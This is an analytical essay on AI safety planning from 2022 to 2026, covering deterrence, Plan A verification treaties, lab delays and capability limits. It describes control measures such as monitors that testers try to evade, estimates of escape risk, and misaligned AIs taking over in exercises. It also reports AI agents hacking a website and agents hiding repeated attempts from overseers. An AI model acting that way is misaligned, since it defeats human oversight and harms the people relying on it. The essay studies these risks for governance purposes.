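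Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had cited Karnofsky's nearcasts in 2023, gave the central role to the US government. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that it would take charge of the race to superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. The leading companies would join more or less voluntarily, their best researchers would move to a secure site, and officials would control the work through a chain of command. The United States would use its lead to make its AI safe, then offer China and others a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on their own AI. This is close to Magma's strategy, with a country in place of the company. Until rivals accept a deal, there are no inspections, and the plan depends on the United States keeping its secrets and its lead.

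Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected rivals to resist such a bid. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which states sabotage any country that tries to dominate AI on its own. They modelled MAIM on nuclear deterrence and argued that sabotage would be relatively easy. The strategy needs no treaty or agency, since each government watches its rivals through its own intelligence services. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, lists two other parts of the strategy in its summary: keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, and making more AI chips in America.

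Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, questioned whether states could see enough for MAIM to work. A rival's progress towards superintelligence may be less obvious than a missile launch, and a government that guesses wrong could attack a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one. Intelligence Rising's designers had already begun to worry that governments would attack the leader because they feared falling behind, and MAIM depends on that fear to keep the peace.

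Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered an American national project and a world of mutual sabotage, but preferred an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, followed by an international halt. In November 2025 the Institute published an example treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Members would track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely.

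The Institute's researchers accepted serious drawbacks because they thought a race would be worse. America would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The research ban looks harder to enforce than the limits on training, because a few people can work on algorithms without a large data centre.

Planners who wanted a treaty mostly agreed on what to inspect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do, because frontier AI requires it and governments can control where chips go or change how they work. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also saw workable approaches, but expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Harack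 argued that investing in verification now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Karnofsky had recommended the same kind of groundwork, though nothing shows that Harack took the idea from him.

### AI 2040 and its five futures

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists as authors Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had worked on *AI 2027*, joined by Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

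After more than a year of forecasting, the AI Futures Project had returned to advising people what to do. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, called Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the method in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while everyone else acts in their own interest and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. Karnofsky had made a similar assumption about Magma, but in Plan A the careful leader is a president instead of a company.

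Kokotajlo admitted that readers might struggle to separate advice from forecast. He told them to treat the main recommendations as advice and nearly everything else as a prediction of what would follow. For instance, Americans in the story receive more income from the government's AI revenue than foreigners do. The authors expect this but would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 election, and the president then has to choose what to do. Kokotajlo described five options in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July.

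- Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", lets American companies race as fast as they can.
- Plan C spends America's lead over China on safety, which allows a delay of a few months at most.
- Plan B does the same and also sabotages Chinese AI to protect the lead.
- Plan S stops the creation of new AI models, though people can go on using existing ones.
- Plan A slows development through an agreement that America and China can both verify.

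Plan C is closest to Karnofsky's original advice. In the scenarios imagined for Plans B, C and D, America tries to negotiate but will not let China check American compliance, so the talks fail. Kokotajlo sympathised with Plan S and thought it much more reasonable than C or D. His main objection was that no total halt would last. A new president might abandon it, and the race would resume with the safety problems still unsolved.

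### The terms of the agreement

Kokotajlo listed Plan A's four principles roughly in order of importance, and the first is to buy time. Both governments forbid the rapid progress that would follow if AIs automated AI research at full speed. Development stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers install monitoring equipment. It then continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, and stops again in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A, had proposed the same stopping point when he criticised Bowman's checklist in 2024.

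Under the second principle, called total research transparency, companies publish what they do in the data centres where they train models, including their methods, but keep customers' conversations private and the model weights secret. Slower progress and open research make it possible to follow the third principle, that companies in many countries should catch up with the leaders.

The last principle is that both sides can reverse the build-up of computing power. Suppose a company is a year away from superintelligence in 2029. Kokotajlo thought that if the agreement collapsed in 2033, companies might have so much more computing power that the remaining work would take a month. Each government therefore needs a way to destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement began.

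Even with the slowdown, the economy in the story grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and governments eventually limit it to doubling once a year. By the later 2030s, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Everyone else can live on a "citizens' dividend", which the government funds by selling a limited number of permits for computing power and robots.

### How each side would check the other

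Alexander described how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal. Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors at the factories could ensure that new chips go only to licensed data centres. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and investigators could use sales records to find many of the others. The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Each country would then move its chips to sites open to the other's auditors.

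Some of the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo pointed out that inspectors could start without it by visiting data centres and checking that the chips were cold and switched off. Keeping the chips off would halt most AI services, perhaps for 6 to 18 months. He estimated that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars and that later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

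The remaining 1.5 percent of chips could supply a secret project. Plan A considers a case in which China hides such a project beneath a hydroelectric power station, and estimates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If a leading company has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, a project with 1.5 percent has about a thirteenth as much. If progress were proportional to computing power, the secret project would need about 13 years to do what the company does in one. The project could move faster by using the research that Plan A makes public, which is why some readers thought the estimate too long.

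The AI Futures Project gave the secret project in this story less than a 10 percent chance of success and concluded that it would not be worth the risk. A reader replied that China might cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow America even if the project failed. This reply overlooks that China would also have to slow almost all of its own AI. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team had disagreed about secret projects and was still very uncertain. Kokotajlo's best argument is that anyone who believes a small hidden project could reach superintelligence quickly should be even more worried about the present race, in which several companies have far more chips.

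The authors suggested two methods for destroying new data centres. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Or America could build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, and China somewhere like Canada, so that either government could seize the other's without attacking its home territory. They called this "mutually assured compute destruction".

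Plan A resembles MAIM, Hendrycks's proposal, and he complained that *AI 2040* did not mention it although he had raised it with the authors before publication. Unlike MAIM, Plan A has both governments agree in advance to make the data centres easy to destroy. Karnofsky's 2022 footnotes had already suggested chips that outsiders could switch off. Kokotajlo, who had commented on drafts, probably knew of the suggestion, but his team may have got the idea elsewhere.

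Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and with them much of its economy. The rival might therefore bet that the government would never act. Kokotajlo replied that the losses should be large, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute, but he agreed that a country might successfully call the other's bluff. He thought this would happen mainly when others believed the danger was modest.

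Davidson's alternative was to ban new data centres and let algorithms improve. If the deal then collapsed, companies would still need years to build more computing power. Kokotajlo found this reasonable but preferred his own version, because governments can destroy data centres but cannot undo algorithmic progress. Extra computing power would also make it easier to use safer designs that run less efficiently.

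### Loss of control

Like company plans, Plan A uses early AI systems to align their successors, but it allows years for the work. Hobbhahn had assumed a company would accept a delay of three months at most. Kokotajlo thought three months was absurdly short, and that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers working alone.

1. AIs from different companies monitor everything that each AI does. Testers train other AIs to evade the monitors, and engineers fix the weaknesses they find.
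2. Researchers change the training and keep the AIs' reasoning readable until they have expert-level AIs that are honest in practice. They cannot yet prove that these AIs will stay honest in every situation.
3. Perhaps a billion of these AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, look for designs that researchers can understand thoroughly or even prove safe.
4. Around 2040, once people are confident in the AIs, they give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to decide ordinary policy.

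The data centres also have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights would take decades, which rules out a quick theft like the one in *AI 2027*.

If the research fails, governments can extend the pause, which Magma could not do once its lead ran out. But people still have to recognise failure. Kokotajlo said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected the plan to go wrong before the third step, when officials approve AIs that only seem aligned. He had a similar worry, and his greatest, that regulators would wrongly approve a dangerous system, most likely in the early years. More time and information would help regulators but could not guarantee good judgement.

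The authors estimate a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, and a 5 to 20 percent chance that they adopt something like it. On those figures, the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is about 4 to 17 percent.

### Concentration of power

Karnofsky's nearcast had said little about whether Magma or IAIA might abuse its position, because he assumed both were good actors. *AI 2040* treats such abuse as one of its two greatest worries. If one company or government controls by far the strongest AIs, it may eventually control the economy and the army too. A slow pace of development helps because a company six months behind can still compete, whereas a leader whose AIs improve themselves could turn the same gap into an overwhelming advantage.

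Kokotajlo compared research transparency to the list of ingredients on food. If companies publish how they train their AIs, outsiders can look for hidden loyalties to a chief executive or a president. Plan A has no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can see what it permits and object. Plan A expresses the hope that honest AI advisers will help voters judge their leaders, but Kokotajlo accepted that these measures might not stop a determined dictator.

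Transparency is also the part of the plan that divided people most. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditors would be enough, while he feared that companies or governments would deceive or corrupt them. Readers objected that published algorithms could help secret projects and that nobody could take them back. Kokotajlo replied that China was probably obtaining much of this research anyway because the companies' security was poor. He still thought governments were less likely to adopt transparency than perhaps any other part of the plan.

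Public debate may also lose sight of research transparency. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted the five points people would mostly discuss, including the deal with China and chip monitoring, and transparency was not among them. Kokotajlo said that in about two of his group's exercises, governments restricted computing power without opening up the research. They learned little about alignment in the time they gained, then a new American administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over. So few games cannot prove much, particularly when the group that wrote the plan runs them, but they show how a simplified Plan A could fail.

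Other critics feared government power more than company power and compared chip tracking to a global surveillance state. Alexander answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten. The tracking would cover AI chips so that neither the US nor China could cheat, and Kokotajlo said it could exclude laptops and small companies' servers because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres.

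### Whether planners should rely on governments

Friedman argued in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that neither country has the abilities Plan A requires. China can direct its industry but lacks open institutions that outsiders can audit, while America has stronger legal institutions but cannot direct companies quickly. In his view, the plan treats each country as having the strengths of both. Outside experts could supply technical knowledge, but not legal authority or the power to enforce decisions.

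A reader of the announcement raised a different political problem. A president who believed in superintelligence might take over the AI companies, which would be popular with voters who distrust them. *AI 2040* does not include a takeover among its plans, although one would concentrate power in the way its authors want to prevent.

These are good reasons for a company to prepare a plan that works without government help, as Hobbhahn did when he left governments almost entirely out of his, but weaker reasons for everyone to ignore governments, because no company can make its rivals slow down. Kokotajlo also argued that experts are bad at predicting what will be politically possible in a few years. By July 2026 his group had run about 100 exercises, and in some of them America and China suddenly agreed to shut AI down after a disaster, usually too late. If governments may act in a panic, someone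 should work out the details of an agreement beforehand, since the effort is small compared with the harm that improvising could do.

After criticism from Richard Ngo and others, he later wished the story had started with regulation inside America, followed by an offer to China. One rule he suggested would make leading companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training, which he thought currently took about half. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. He argued that China would gain little because much of its progress comes from copying American work.

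*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog Cotra helped start, describes Plan A as an arms control deal and calls the basic idea old and simple. Kokotajlo and Lifland certainly knew the 2022 nearcasts, but planners could have come up with the idea of a treaty between rivals in many other ways.

### Where governments stood in 2026

No government had adopted anything like Plan A. In July, Axios described a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo was encouraged that the administration, after opposing almost all AI regulation, had ordered a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because users might get around its safeguards.

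Kokotajlo guessed that China's leaders did not yet take loss of control seriously and believed time was on their side. He expected them to want a deal only if they came to fear the technology or realised they would not catch up. The United Nations brief on verification was advisory and did not commit any government to inspections.

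## From an assumed lead to real delays, 2022 to 2026

No government had agreed to slow AI down by late 2026, so the length of any delay depended on how long the companies thought they could wait. Planners were allowing for much shorter delays than they had in 2022. Karnofsky gave Magma a lead of 6 to 24 months. Bowman told Anthropic to prepare for a pause but did not say how long a pause it could survive. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn planned for a company that would accept a delay of no more than three months. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer's Magma starts within a few months of the frontier and may have no lead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a lead of about two months when its committee votes.

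Karnofsky was writing about the time Magma had before a less careful rival caught up, and Hobbhahn about the time a company was willing to wait. A company with a year's lead and impatient investors may wait only a few weeks, while a very cautious company with no lead can wait only by letting others pass it. By 2025, two researchers at Redwood Research were planning for different levels of willingness to wait as well as different leads.

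### Plans for companies less careful than Magma

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) worried that much safety planning assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead, like Magma, the company he had used in his 2023 talk. He now distinguished four situations.

- The safety-case regime. The developer is cautious enough that overall risk would be minimal if everyone behaved the same way. Shlegeris took this to mean less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of use, and less than 5 percent if they try hard to defeat its safeguards.
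- The rushed reasonable developer. It cares about misalignment but is in too much of a hurry to install safeguards carefully.
- The rushed unreasonable developer. It is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- Existential war. The developer is fighting an enemy whose victory it considers as bad as an AI takeover, so it should accept much more risk.

Shlegeris then imagined an unreasonable company in which ten employees take misalignment seriously. Like Magma, they can try to gather evidence of danger, install safeguards, and align an AI well enough to hand research over to it. But they have perhaps 3 percent of the company's computing power, and colleagues will remove any safeguard that slows their own work. He therefore favoured control techniques that one team can run on its own.

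He also suggested that if the careless company is clearly ahead, careful companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt, even before reducing the risks from their own AI. If several companies are about equally advanced, in his view the ten employees should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company, because people at other companies can do the research that everyone shares.

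Rohin Shah objected that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. He accepted that the ten might monitor the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disturb few people. He guessed that they would get about 0.3 percent of the computing power, though he thought they could still do useful work with it. Another commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withheld, and that team's experience supports Shah's lower estimate.

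Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped develop these ideas, extended them in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, published in October 2025. Each plan is for a different level of political will and a different amount of available time.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Largely end the race, spread AI development over the decade and invest heavily in safety and security |
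| B | The American government, which makes its companies' lead a top security priority | 1 to 3 years | Protect and extend the lead, and use it to reduce the risk of misalignment |
| C | The leading company, without much help from government | 2 to 9 months | Spend much of the lead on safety before trusting AIs with the research |
| D | 10 to 30 employees of a leading company that does not take the problem seriously | Little or none | Use a small budget for cheap safeguards and alignment work |

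Magma's lead of 6 to 24 months falls partly in Plan C and partly in Plan B. Greenblatt expected much more than nine months only if a government helped. Under his scheme, people can also help without doing technical research, because persuading a company's leaders to take misalignment seriously would move the world from Plan D to Plan C.

The post links to Shlegeris's essay, and Shlegeris had openly borrowed from Karnofsky in 2023. This connects Greenblatt to the nearcasts, but only through the general question of what a developer should do with its lead. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, reused the plan letters for an American president's options, so its Plan A is different and more detailed.

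### What a delay might be worth

Clymer's example, in which AI makes safety research ten times as fast for 8 months, is a reason to value even a short delay if it comes late enough. In general, a delay of T months at s times the normal speed yields sT months of progress, which is (s − 1)T more than usual. The same arithmetic gives these results for other delays:

| Delay | Source of the figure | Progress at ten times normal speed | Gain over normal speed |
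|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay of late 2026 | 60 weeks | About 1 year |
| 3 months | Hobbhahn's limit | 2.5 years | 2.25 years |
| 6 months | The least Karnofsky gave Magma | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| 8 months | Clymer's example | 6.7 years | 6 years |
| 24 months | The most Karnofsky gave Magma | 20 years | 18 years |

These figures are probably much too high, partly because they assume that AI already makes research ten times as fast on the first day of the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, in which research becomes ten times as fast over 18 months. The AI covers the upper half of its range of ability in the last three months. Because research speed rises exponentially with ability in this scenario, it is only about 3.2 (√10) times the starting speed after 15 months. A company that uses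 up its lead early therefore gets little of the benefit. If Anthropic's safety research had sped up only by the factor of 1.97 that METR estimated for the company's AI progress as a whole, six weeks would yield about 12 weeks of progress instead of 60.

Computing power is another limit. In the same scenario, if a company multiplies the computing power it gives to safety by k, it learns 0.5 + 0.5√k times as fast. Moving every chip to safety multiplies the safety share by 20 but the rate of learning by only about 2.74. Moving just the chips that had been doing other research multiplies the rate by 2.16. To learn ten times as fast through extra computing power alone, the company would need to give safety 361 times as much. The formula is an assumption, but it is reasonable to think that research does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips.

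People also have to check the work. Suppose a quarter of safety research is reading, judging and deciding, and AI cannot speed that part up. If the rest goes ten times as fast, the whole goes 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10), or about 3.1, times as fast, and Clymer's 8 months yield about 25 months of research instead of 80. The 2026 experiments in which AI agents hid or played down their repeated attempts suggest that checking could take more than a quarter of the effort.

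### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

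In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He was also responding to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

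OpenAI also slowed down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger run until it had new safeguards. He explained that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI was therefore reacting to a problem it had found, while Anthropic later described its own delay as a precaution.

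On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment methods and the security of its model weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei expected continued smaller-scale research to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

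Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into making later models more capable, so that a new model doesn't immediately speed up work on its successor. He recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the 14-day wait as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier.

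The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates for the longer wait depend on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027, and all the estimates are very uncertain.

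The wait has a larger effect than its length suggests because it applies to each new model, which slows the process by which AI improves AI. The pretraining delay happens once, and researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the better methods when the run starts.

Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that it is substantial for Anthropic, since six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But giving up that time does not delay dangerous AI for long if everyone continues the research that leads to it.

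The delay may still be useful for security, which depends more on staff time than on the speed of AI. A hundred employees working for six weeks do about 11 person-years of work. By Clymer's standard, Anthropic has started late, and six weeks will not be enough for protections that take years to build.

### Links to earlier plans

Anthropic's leaders almost certainly knew of the nearcasts, because Karnofsky is married to the company's president, but that does not show that the nearcasts caused the delay. Amodei explained the delay through his "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic's good practices push other companies to match them. He denied that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he rejected stopping altogether on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an appeal to inaction risk.

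The 14-day wait is closer to the AI Futures Project's work on "deployment lags", published before Amodei's essay. Lifland pointed this out without saying that Amodei had borrowed the idea. Lifland's own response has a documented history, since he examined Magma's chances in 2022 and now refers to the plans in *AI 2040*. He still wants a pause followed by an agreement with China, but if China is determined to race, he would have companies resume as slowly as they can without losing to it. Magma might have used its lead in much the same way, but Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

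### Limits on ability instead of time

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The limits resemble the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, except that companies would share them, so a careful company would be less likely to fall behind when it stopped.

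The limits need a measure that everyone accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, its perplexity is 8. Perplexity gives one number for the whole model, and companies can use it without first agreeing on which tasks count as dangerous.

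Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

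Kaplan's last objection is the most serious for anyone who shares Karnofsky's 2023 view that models are safer when they learn mostly by prediction, because a limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to rely more on other kinds of training. A better measure might combine perplexity with tests of what a model can do, but companies would then have to agree on the tests.

### Whether one company should slow down alone

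Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the world needs. A commenter on the post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put rough numbers on the argument. If a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is about 80 percent when it moves quickly and only 60 percent when a rival does, it should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

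A short delay is different from stopping, though. Suppose it raises the company's own chance of a good outcome from 80 to 85 percent but adds a probability q that the rival takes the lead for good. The delay is worthwhile if 85 − 25q is more than 80, so q must be below 20 percent. A six-week delay may well meet that condition. The calculation depends on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and each company has a reason to believe this about itself.

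Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, challenged the assumption that a careful company must stay in front. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still influence others from behind, though less strongly. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so he thought getting other companies to match them would do too little good to justify encouraging those companies to race. If he is right, Anthropic loses less by slowing down than Amodei fears.

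A company might even slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own AI's ability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the companies and safety research all start level, and the effective yearly rate of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β), both companies do at least as well by keeping pace with safety research as by racing.

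For example, if both companies' profits grow 50 percent a year when they race together, and safety advances at half their top speed, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is about a 22 percent chance of disaster in a year. When the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, the companies may settle into either racing or pacing, and at high risk only pacing is stable. In the pacing strategy, a company that is ahead stops on its own at some distance beyond safety and waits until safety or its rival catches up. Magma's delay makes sense for the same reason, since a follower that is behind adds no new danger. But this holds only while the lead lasts, and Amodei says that real leads are a few months.

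Fudenberg and Koh thanked Kokotajlo for helpful conversations, which links their model to the planners who had followed Karnofsky. Their results also suggest that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new abilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* had already suggested that companies find ways to prove how far ahead they are without revealing how they got there. Amodei wants all frontier companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

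Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that evaluators could restrain a company by themselves. He argued that bank inspectors matter because the government can punish banks. He noted in September that Amodei's concern had not been enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. This is a strong argument for laws, which Amodei also wants, but it doesn't show that a voluntary delay is useless before such laws exist. Lifland thought the 14-day wait would at least give Anthropic practice at slowing down.

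Outsiders cannot yet tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One reader of Amodei's announcement wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The evaluators inside Anthropic could find out by comparing how the company used its chips during the delay with its earlier plans. Rivals would need the same information before they could match the delay with any confidence.
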